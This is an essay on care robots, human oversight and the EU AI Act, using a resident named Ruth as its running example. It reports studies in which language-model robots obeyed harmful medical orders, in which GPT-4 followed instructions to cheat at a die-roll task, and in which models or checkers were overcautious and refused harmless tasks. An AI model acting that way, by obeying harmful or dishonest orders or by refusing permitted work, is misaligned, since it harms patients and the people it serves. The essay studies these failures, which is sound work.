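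Most robots in use still repeat a single task, usually in a factory, according to *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026). The paper cites a projection that makers will ship about 82,000 humanoids this year, up from about 2,500 in 2024. In care, developers have built early medical assistants and companions for lonely people. Therapists also use QT, a child-sized humanoid, with autistic children. The therapist writes QT's script and stays in the room (Parks, 2025, *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*).

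Reliability is a large part of the problem. Rachman and colleagues point out that if a robot makes 10,000 movements a day and 99 per cent of its movements go as intended, it still makes 100 mistakes a day.

### How makers write values in

Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* lists semantic, physical and operational layers. Semantic safety concerns meaning, such as knowing not to serve peanuts to someone with an allergy. Physical safety includes avoiding collisions.

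For the semantic layer, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), a team at Google DeepMind, proposed a "robot constitution" in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. It is a list of rules in plain English that developers place in front of every request to the model. The researchers had AI models write most of the rules:

1. They start with a photograph of an ordinary home or office.
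2. A model suggests a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator makes the change.
3. The model imagines good and bad instructions for that scene and writes a rule against the bad ones.
4. A merging program goes through the rules and keeps one only if it adds something new and does not conflict with the rest.
5. A model looks for cases in which a rule would give the wrong result and amends it. Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human, for example, would forbid surgery, so the amended version speaks of minimising harm.

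People then review the result. The researchers meant these constitutions for research, not for working robots, but the sample rules show what Ruth could expect. One list of 64 rules tells the robot to follow instructions carefully, report problems to the right staff, respect privacy and "obtain consent before performing any actions". The consent rule protects her, but the list opens by telling the robot always to put people's safety and well-being first. A model could take that as a reason to press her to take her medicine, because missed doses are bad for her, or to leave her alone, because pressure is distressing. The rules on privacy and reporting also conflict if she asks the robot not to tell anyone. The model that interprets the list settles these conflicts, and the people who approved the list may never have considered them.

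Because a model can misread its rules, or an attacker can trick it, designers add a second model that checks plans before the robot acts. Arkin's ethical governor for weapons uses the same idea, but with fixed logic instead of a learned model. Zhu and colleagues built three such checks. One reviews the instruction before planning starts, another reviews each proposed action, and the last reviews steps that are hard to undo, such as opening the gripper or pouring. Each gives a safety score and blocks anything that doesn't score above a threshold. All three use the same written policy as the planner, which users can edit.

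These checks would do little for Ruth. The models receive the instruction, camera images, the robot's state and a short history of its actions, but no speech from bystanders, so they might see her turn her head away but would not hear her refuse. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a simpler checker that judges only the wording of the task. "Give Ruth her tablet" reads the same whether or not she wants it. The checker also missed 419 of 1,285 ethically sensitive descriptions, about a third.

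A layer of control below the models limits force, speed and distance. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that their planner stops a humanoid when a person comes near and restarts it when the area is clear. Google DeepMind cautions that its stopping feature is not a guaranteed safety system. Stopping whenever a person is near suits a warehouse, but a care robot has to be near a person to hand over a tablet. Physical limits also don't account for consent, since a robot that gently pressed a tablet against Ruth's closed lips might break none of them.

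### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests

To find out whether written rules help, Sermanet and colleagues built a set of tests called ASIMOV. A model reads about a situation, sometimes with a picture, and decides whether an instruction is undesirable or, if the model has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The researchers compare the model's answers with people's. Some situations come from American hospital records of injuries. In one, a recycling robot is told to ignore a watching child and crush the rubbish.

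The researchers tried 339 constitutions. With the best one, the model's answers matched people's 84.3 per cent of the time, averaged over two conditions. In normal use, the model scored 83.6 per cent with no constitution and 87.7 per cent with the best one. In the other condition, the researchers told the model to swap good and bad but still obey any constitution it had, and it scored 33.6 per cent without one and 80.9 per cent with the best one. The comparison favours the constitutions somewhat, because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question. Still, written rules seem to matter most when a model's own judgment has failed.

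The best-scoring constitution is about 298,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues write that "humans have the final say" because people can read and edit the text, but few managers of care homes would read one that long. A version with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters, a few pages, scored 82.3 per cent, two points lower. That seems a small loss for rules that a nurse can read in ten minutes.

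In a live demonstration of such rules, the checking model refused to let someone cut a banana because it was fragile, and refused to let them cut an egg because it was a living thing. The researchers consider the first refusal a clear failure, but the second a moral question on which people differ. They conclude that each community should amend the rules to fit its values.

A second version tested whether models understand danger well enough to prevent it. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested the leading models of September 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

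| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury | 319 written scenarios, such as a toddler with his grandmother's pill in his mouth | 92.3 per cent correct on average for the three largest models |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | The same scenarios | 74 per cent correct at best |
| Recognise the danger in a video | 287 generated clips | Worse than with text for every family of models |
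| Respect a robot's physical limits, such as the weight it can lift | 164 generated pictures | Violations in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases |

The models were better at recognising a danger than at judging what to do about it, and a robot needs both abilities. Hansen and Xu report that the newer July 2026 planner outperformed its predecessor and rival models at following safety instructions and noticing people. Google DeepMind has also added a test of whether a planner refuses unsafe commands and asks a person when it is uncertain, which is close to what Ruth needs.

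For the 2025 version, five people labelled each written scenario, and the researchers discarded those on which the labellers disagreed too much. This makes the answers reliable, but it also removes the kind of case on which reasonable nurses differ, so better scores cannot show how a robot would handle such cases. *ARC* (2026) notes that even the newest test does not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. If its robot scored highly, a care home would still not know whether the robot may handle prescription drugs at all.

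### Orders a care robot should refuse

A robot that defers to people also has to refuse some of their orders. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which robots controlled by language models acted on violent or discriminatory instructions. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested hospital robots for this behaviour. They gave 72 models control of a simulated robot in a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor, and issued 270 harmful orders, such as giving patient A the medicine labelled for patient B or refusing water to a patient because she spoke a foreign language.

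On average, the models' responses violated American medical ethics in 54.4 per cent of cases, and individual models ranged from 6.3 to 98.1 per cent. Claude models averaged 13.5 per cent and Llama models 80.7 per cent. Models with private weights had much lower violation rates than those anyone can download, and newer models had lower rates than older ones. Extra training on medical texts made no significant difference overall. The models refused plausible-sounding orders, such as changing the settings on a life-support machine, less often than openly destructive ones.

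A reminder to behave responsibly lowered the violation rate of the 17 worst models only from 90.1 to 84.6 per cent. The same reminder made one small medical model refuse 96.3 per cent of harmless orders. Excess caution also harms residents, for example when a robot leaves someone thirsty by refusing to fetch water.

These figures measure plans rather than physical movements. One AI model wrote the orders and another judged the responses, though the researchers checked 45 judgments by hand and found them sound. Every order came from someone with bad intentions or bad judgment. None of the nine categories covers a patient who declines a treatment that a well-meaning nurse ordered, so a model could pass the test and still handle Ruth's case badly.

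The danger persists in newer models. In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 92 simulated tasks and 13 with a real robot arm. The rate of harmful or dangerous runs ranged from 9 to 77 per cent. One model dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and another carried a cup of milk over a power strip. With the three checks in place, harm fell for every model, and four caused none on the real arm. However, 13 tasks are too few to show that a robot is safe to leave with frail people. Some models became overcautious when a real person was present, which they had not done in simulation.

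### Whether a refusal needs a person to answer it

All these tests measure whether a robot does the right thing. Care ethics, a tradition in feminist philosophy, starts instead from the fact that everyone depends on other people at some point. Its standard for an arrangement is whether people notice and meet one another's needs. Parks uses four stages from the political theorist Joan Tronto: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, meeting it competently, and letting the person who receives care respond.

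Ruth's robot might notice her refusal and handle the tablet competently, but it cannot take responsibility, and her response has no effect unless it reaches somebody who can act on it. Parks argues that a decision lacks legitimacy, even if the outcome is good, when no recognisable person can explain, apologise or put things right. AI should act as a "care prosthesis" that extends a carer's attention, as a night-vision system extends a driver's, without replacing the carer.

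This view is more convincing about what follows a refusal than about the refusal itself. A robot that always takes the tablet away when Ruth refuses it respects her decision, even if nobody understands it. But a refusal is often also a message. Somebody has to hear about her dizziness, change the prescription, and answer to her if the tablets have already caused a fall. Similarly, she can sensibly consent to a new drug only if somebody takes responsibility for the explanation she is given.

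A robot's body can also affect how free a resident is to refuse. Küçükuncular (2026), in *Robots and AI are not one moral category*, argues that a machine's position, nearness and touch can influence people and make refusal harder. A robot waiting beside the bed is harder to ignore than a reminder on a phone. But some residents may find it easier to refuse a machine than a tired nurse whose feelings they want to spare.

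*Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (Sim and Choo, 2026) reports similar concerns among people who tried AI systems for emotional support and for advance care planning, in which people record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Participants worried less about accuracy than about who made the decision and who was responsible for it. They asked whether a system would make *their* decision or the *right* one, and distrusted systems that seemed to improve on their stated wishes. A robot would make that mistake if it reasoned that Ruth normally takes her tablets and so does not really mean her refusal.

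The main reply is that many homes already offer too little human attention. Rachman and colleagues imagine a crowded care home in 2036 whose exhausted staff barely know the residents. Robots take over the laundry, coffee and restocking, which gives the staff time to talk. Google DeepMind credits Brady, among others, with Gemini Robotics 2, so the article is not a neutral forecast, but its comparison is fair. Without a robot at her door, Ruth may get 90 seconds with a nurse, or see nobody until ten o'clock.

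The two sides can agree about laundry, but medicine is harder because the evening round may be the only time a nurse sees some residents. Suppose the nurse spends three minutes with each of 40 residents, or two hours in all. If a robot delivers the tablets and four residents refuse them, the nurse can spend ten minutes with each of those four and still have 80 minutes for anyone who is lonely or unwell. If the home cuts the nurse's hours instead, the other 36 residents lose their three minutes and get nothing in return. The robot is the same in both cases, so the home's managers should answer for the difference.

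They should also be held responsible for the number of alerts. A nurse who receives 50 in an evening will miss some. If Ruth has a stroke after a week of refusals that nobody followed up, the nurse could easily become a moral crumple zone and take the blame.

### Stopping the robot without changing its rules

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027.

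If such a code forbade deception, a robot that followed it would not trick Ruth to complete its delivery. But putting human control first settles conflicts between a person and a machine, and here two people disagree, because the nurse wants Ruth to take the tablet and Ruth does not want to. Although the nurse has authority over the robot's work, Ruth has authority over her own body, so a care robot also needs a rule that the person it is about to touch or treat can always stop it, whoever gave the order.

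Suppose Ruth's robot has that rule. Küçükuncular writes that the power to override a robot must be practical and "not merely nominal", so a stop button on the robot's back is useless to someone who cannot get out of bed. A spoken "no" has to stop the robot, and so does a raised hand, for residents who have lost their speech after a stroke. Dementia makes this harder, because a resident may refuse a pill without understanding what it is for. The robot should still stop, since it is in no position to judge whether she understands. A person who can be held accountable for that judgment should make it.

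If the robot's stop works, Ruth has the final say over whether she swallows the tablet. But other people's rules determine whether the robot returns in ten minutes or lectures her, whether her daughter hears about it, and whether she is recorded as "unwell" or "uncooperative". Hearing the same speech every evening can wear her down even if she refuses the tablet every time.

*Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots* (2026) cites a principle from Luciano Floridi and colleagues that people should always be able to take back a decision they have delegated. The home can do this by rewriting the rules or returning the robot. Ruth has no decision to take back under this principle because she never delegated one.

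A resident should not control every rule her care robot follows. If she could tell it to leave tablets lying about, she would be deciding about her neighbour's safety as well as her own. But many of the rules concern only her: how often the robot may ask, whether it may touch her, whether it gives reasons, and who outside the staff learns of a missed dose. Sermanet and colleagues point out that users can add and remove rules, because a constitution is ordinary text. In a care home, the "user" is normally whoever bought the robot. The home could instead have a nurse and each new resident write the rules that concern only the resident, and revise them together when she changes her mind.

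## The European duty of human oversight and what experiments show

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and most of its duties concern AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee those systems. It mainly binds the "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market, while Article 26 binds the "deployer", which uses the system in its work. In a care home that uses a robot, the Act gives the power to step in to an overseer whom the home appoints, but it does not require the home to let residents write the robot's rules.

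### What an overseer must be able to do

The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which is the official text with the 2026 amendments, lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour.
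2. Stay aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The provider can build safeguards into the system, tell the deployer what to do, or both. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must then find people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use of the system if there is reason to think it puts people at risk. Fines for breaking these rules fall on providers and deployers, not on the employees who oversee the system. A large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

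Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each act, so a person on the loop may be enough. The main exception is software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities.

An override can exist and still be useless, like the one the Ethiopian crew tried on the 737 MAX. Only the word "effectively" in Article 14 excludes such an override, and the article does not define it.

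### Which machines the duty reaches

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use, such as in hiring or border control, or because it is part of a product. Most machines that move come under the product rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two conditions for being high-risk under those rules. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require an independent assessment or an equivalent check before the product is sold.

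Software can be a safety component even if safety is not its purpose. Camera software that stops a factory robot when someone enters its enclosure is a safety component, and so is software that aims a crop sprayer, because it could fail to detect a person in the field.

Even so, Article 14 does not apply directly to every high-risk product. All the high-risk requirements apply to lifts, toys and medical devices. Very little of the Act applies directly to cars, trains and aircraft, but the Commission has to take the requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for those sectors. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also stopped Article 14 from applying directly to machinery, which includes most robots.

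| Machine | Does Article 14 apply directly? |
|---|---|
| Supervised cars and driverless taxis | No, but EU vehicle rules must take its requirements into account |
| Aircraft safety systems | No, but EU aviation rules must take its requirements into account |
| Targeting software and autonomous weapons | No, because the Act excludes purely military systems |
| Factory, warehouse and most household robots | No, but the machinery rules must include similar requirements by August 2028 |
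| Care robots that are medical devices needing independent assessment | Yes, from August 2028 |

A robot that only carries tablets to Ruth's bedside would probably count as machinery. If its maker sold it to monitor her condition and advise on treatment, it could be a medical device, even if it looked the same and made the same mistakes. In either case, the care home chooses the overseer described in Article 14, so the article does not give Ruth herself a right to stop the machine.

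### The postponed dates

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. Lawmakers had planned to apply it to high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 and to products a year later, but they have postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley.

A model already on sale by the relevant date is exempt from the human oversight requirement until someone significantly changes its design. A private hospital could therefore buy a new unit of an old robot model in 2031 that never had to meet the requirement. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

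The main official reason for the delay is a lack of technical standards, which would tell manufacturers how to meet the requirements. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, which a delay does not fix.

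### Robots as machinery and as defective products

For most robots, the more important law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery and applies from January 2027. It already includes a rule that if a mobile machine that works by itself needs supervision, a remote supervisor must receive enough information to see what it is doing, get a warning of danger, and be able to stop it. The machine must not run when this supervision function is off. By 2 August 2028 the Commission must add requirements that reflect those for high-risk AI. The machinery rules also apply in Northern Ireland, and a memorandum published by its Assembly lists the potential for human oversight among these requirements.

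The EU's 2024 directive on liability for defective products deals with harm after it has happened. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. In deciding whether a product was defective, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect that the evidence makes likely.

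The parents of the child hurt by Matthias's robot dog would therefore not need to show that Sony should have foreseen the gallop. Sony might still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence.

The directive also limits what a maker gains by blaming an overseer. The Florida jury in the Key Largo case made Tesla pay only a third of the compensation because it found the driver responsible for the rest. Under the European rule, the maker of a defective car owes the victims full compensation even if a third party also contributed to the crash, though the maker can try to recover part of it from that person. This protects the victims but doesn't determine who deserves the blame.

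### Green's criticism

Laws that require human oversight assume that people can do it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found that nobody had tested this assumption. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because officials can point to the person in charge. When something goes wrong, agencies and software companies can shift the blame to low-level staff, who become a "moral crumple zone".

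Green proposes moving the burden from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case.

This criticism only partly fits Article 14. The AI Act makes the provider responsible for the design and the deployer responsible for the staff, so it protects the nearest employee better than a rule that only demands a human decision. But it does not require providers to show, before selling a system, that overseers prevent harm. Under the Act, overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias, though people can be aware of the bias without resisting it.

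Walter (2023) went further in a policy brief, writing that the Act did not consider human error in supervising AI. That is too strong, because the Act has a passage on automation bias. But Walter is right to propose using human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm.

The effect of the oversight duty will depend largely on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how well oversight works. Uber's test car in Tempe would have done well on a checklist because it had a trained operator, a working brake and a rule against using phones. An experiment that measured how often operators noticed a staged failure after two hours of uneventful driving might have revealed the problem.

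### When a reviewer makes things better

Whether review helps depends on how often the machine is wrong and how well the reviewer can tell. Suppose a machine makes mistakes in a share *e* of its decisions, and a person reviews them all. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the mistakes, but wrongly overrides a share *w* of the correct decisions. The error rate after review is:

final error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

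The part *e*(1 − *c*) counts mistakes that the reviewer missed, and (1 − *e*)*w* counts correct decisions that the reviewer spoiled.

If *e* = 0.05, *c* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.02, the machine gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. The reviewer corrects 15 of these, leaving 35, but wrongly overrides 19 of the 950 correct ones. That makes 54 errors, so review raises the error rate from 5 to 5.4 per cent, even though the reviewer leaves 98 per cent of the correct decisions alone.

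Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, or equivalently if *c*/*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. This condition becomes harder to meet as the machine improves.

| Machine's error rate | *c* must be more than this many times *w* | Error rate after review, if *c* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 15.6% |
| 5% | 19 | 5.4% |
| 1% | 99 | 2.7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2.1% |

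This reviewer helps only if the machine's error rate is above *w*/(*c* + *w*), which is 6.25 per cent here. Experiments show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

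A person's *c* and *w* can also change. A better machine can lower *c* as well as *e*, because people become complacent. The number of machines each person watches also matters. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the management term "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, and argue that designers need to find the equivalent for people who oversee AI agents.

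The formula treats every mistake as equally bad, which is often wrong for machines that can hurt people. In the example with 1,000 decisions, the reviewer prevents 15 of the machine's mistakes and adds 19 new ones. The review is worthwhile if each prevented mistake would have been at least 1.3 times as harmful as each added one. Stopping a mower for a molehill wastes a few seconds, while failing to stop it for a fawn kills the fawn. A reviewer who can only stop the mower can therefore make many mistakes and still do good. This reasoning fails where stopping is dangerous, as it is for a car on a freeway.

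Reviewing fewer decisions can also work better than reviewing all of them. Suppose the machine flags the 10 per cent of its decisions it is least certain about, and gets 30 per cent of those wrong. If its overall error rate is 5 per cent, it gets about 2.2 per cent of the others wrong. If the same reviewer checks only the flagged decisions, the final error rate falls to about 4.2 per cent, for a tenth of the work. But this depends on the machine detecting when it is uncertain. It would not have helped in Tempe, where the software did not detect the danger until the last moments.

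### When software removes the overseer's choices

If people make poor choices under pressure, a designer can let software rule out the bad ones. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects safety and the overseer's sense of responsibility. They showed 274 people ten short videos in which an autonomous delivery drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. A sound alerted the participant, and ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

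A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe. Participants could choose from six, four, two or one of the actions, depending on their group. The correct action was always available in the first nine videos. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced one. The researchers then asked participants how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

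Participants with one option chose more accurately and faster than the others. They also felt that they were less responsible for the crash, could have done less to prevent it and knew less about it. Leaving two or four options instead of six made no significant difference to accuracy or felt responsibility. The only design that improved safety therefore also weakened people's sense of responsibility.

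Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this option a pseudo-choice because it could not rescue the drone. They argue that oversight built on such choices should not satisfy the AI Act. They also found that participants held the AI and its developer about equally responsible, as though the software were a moral agent.

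The participants with one option were arguably right to feel less responsible, since they could do little but confirm the software's choice. More troubling, participants with two or more options felt more responsible for the drone crash in the last video, although no available action could have prevented it. A company could exploit this by giving its overseers a second button that changes nothing important. This gives regulators another reason not to rely on overseers' own sense of responsibility.

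The study probably makes the one-option design look better than it is, because the simulated AI made no mistakes in the nine videos used to measure accuracy. A real system would sometimes grey out the right action, and an overseer with one option could not correct it. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake, and experienced drone operators might behave differently.

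### Giving a machine a goal instead of an order

The reviewers discussed so far want the right result, but people can also hand work to a machine because they would rather not do the wrong thing themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025). In the main task, participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers, which gave them a reason to lie.

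About 95 per cent of the participants who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who wrote explicit rules for a machine to report them. Another group set the machine's goal on a dial that ran from accuracy to profit, which let them get a false report without telling the machine to lie. Only 12 to 16 per cent of this group chose full honesty.

The researchers also had people write instructions for language models and for human assistants. When told to cheat fully in the die task, GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time and the human assistants 42 per cent. Specific prohibitions in the models' instructions reduced the cheating but usually did not end it. People who delegate to a machine may therefore lose the check that a human subordinate provides on dishonest orders.

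The participants told small lies for small sums, and a person who would misreport a die roll might never risk injuring someone. But the dial resembles real controls. A delivery company could set its vans to favour speed over caution without ordering them to pass cyclists too closely. An overseer whose pay depended on deliveries would then have little reason to intervene. Article 14 concerns whether someone can stop such a van, but a better stop button would not help if that person preferred the faster setting.

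### Whether responsibility is worth extra mistakes

The reviewer in the earlier example added four mistakes to every 1,000 decisions. An organisation might still want to keep that reviewer so that a person remains responsible for each decision.

There is a good case for doing so. Someone who suffers harm can ask a reviewer for an explanation or an apology. The formula also covers only one decision at a time, while a person can notice a pattern. If an update makes a fleet of robots repeat the same mistake, and a reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of noticing it each time, the chance of noticing it at least once in ten cases is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. The reviewer can then have the whole fleet stopped, which may prevent far more harm than the wrong overrides caused. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent. A reviewer who lacks the necessary information will miss the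 mistake every time, as apparently happened before the strike on the school in Minab.

The first objection is that the four people who suffer the extra mistakes do so partly for the benefit of whoever wants a person to hold responsible. Article 14 does not support this trade, because its stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks, and it does not mention responsibility. It may also be unfair to hold the reviewer answerable. On Baum and colleagues' account, people are answerable for a harm only if they had a real earlier chance to guard against it, and someone who cannot tell good decisions from bad ones hardly has that chance. The provider and the deployer can answer for the machine without any reviewer, as the British law on self-driving cars will require of companies.

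A defender of review can reply that a company responsible for a fleet answers for an error rate, while some people are owed a decision about their own case. That is persuasive for detention without trial, as in the Adams case, but much less so for braking, since a driver who brakes by reflex doesn't consider the pedestrian personally either. For decisions made in seconds, a person can notice patterns and stop the fleet without reviewing each act, which avoids most cases where a person wrongly overrides the system.

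If an organisation keeps a reviewer who makes results worse, it should have to measure how much worse they are and tell the people affected. The manager who accepted the worse results should answer for the extra mistakes, because the reviewer did not choose the arrangement.
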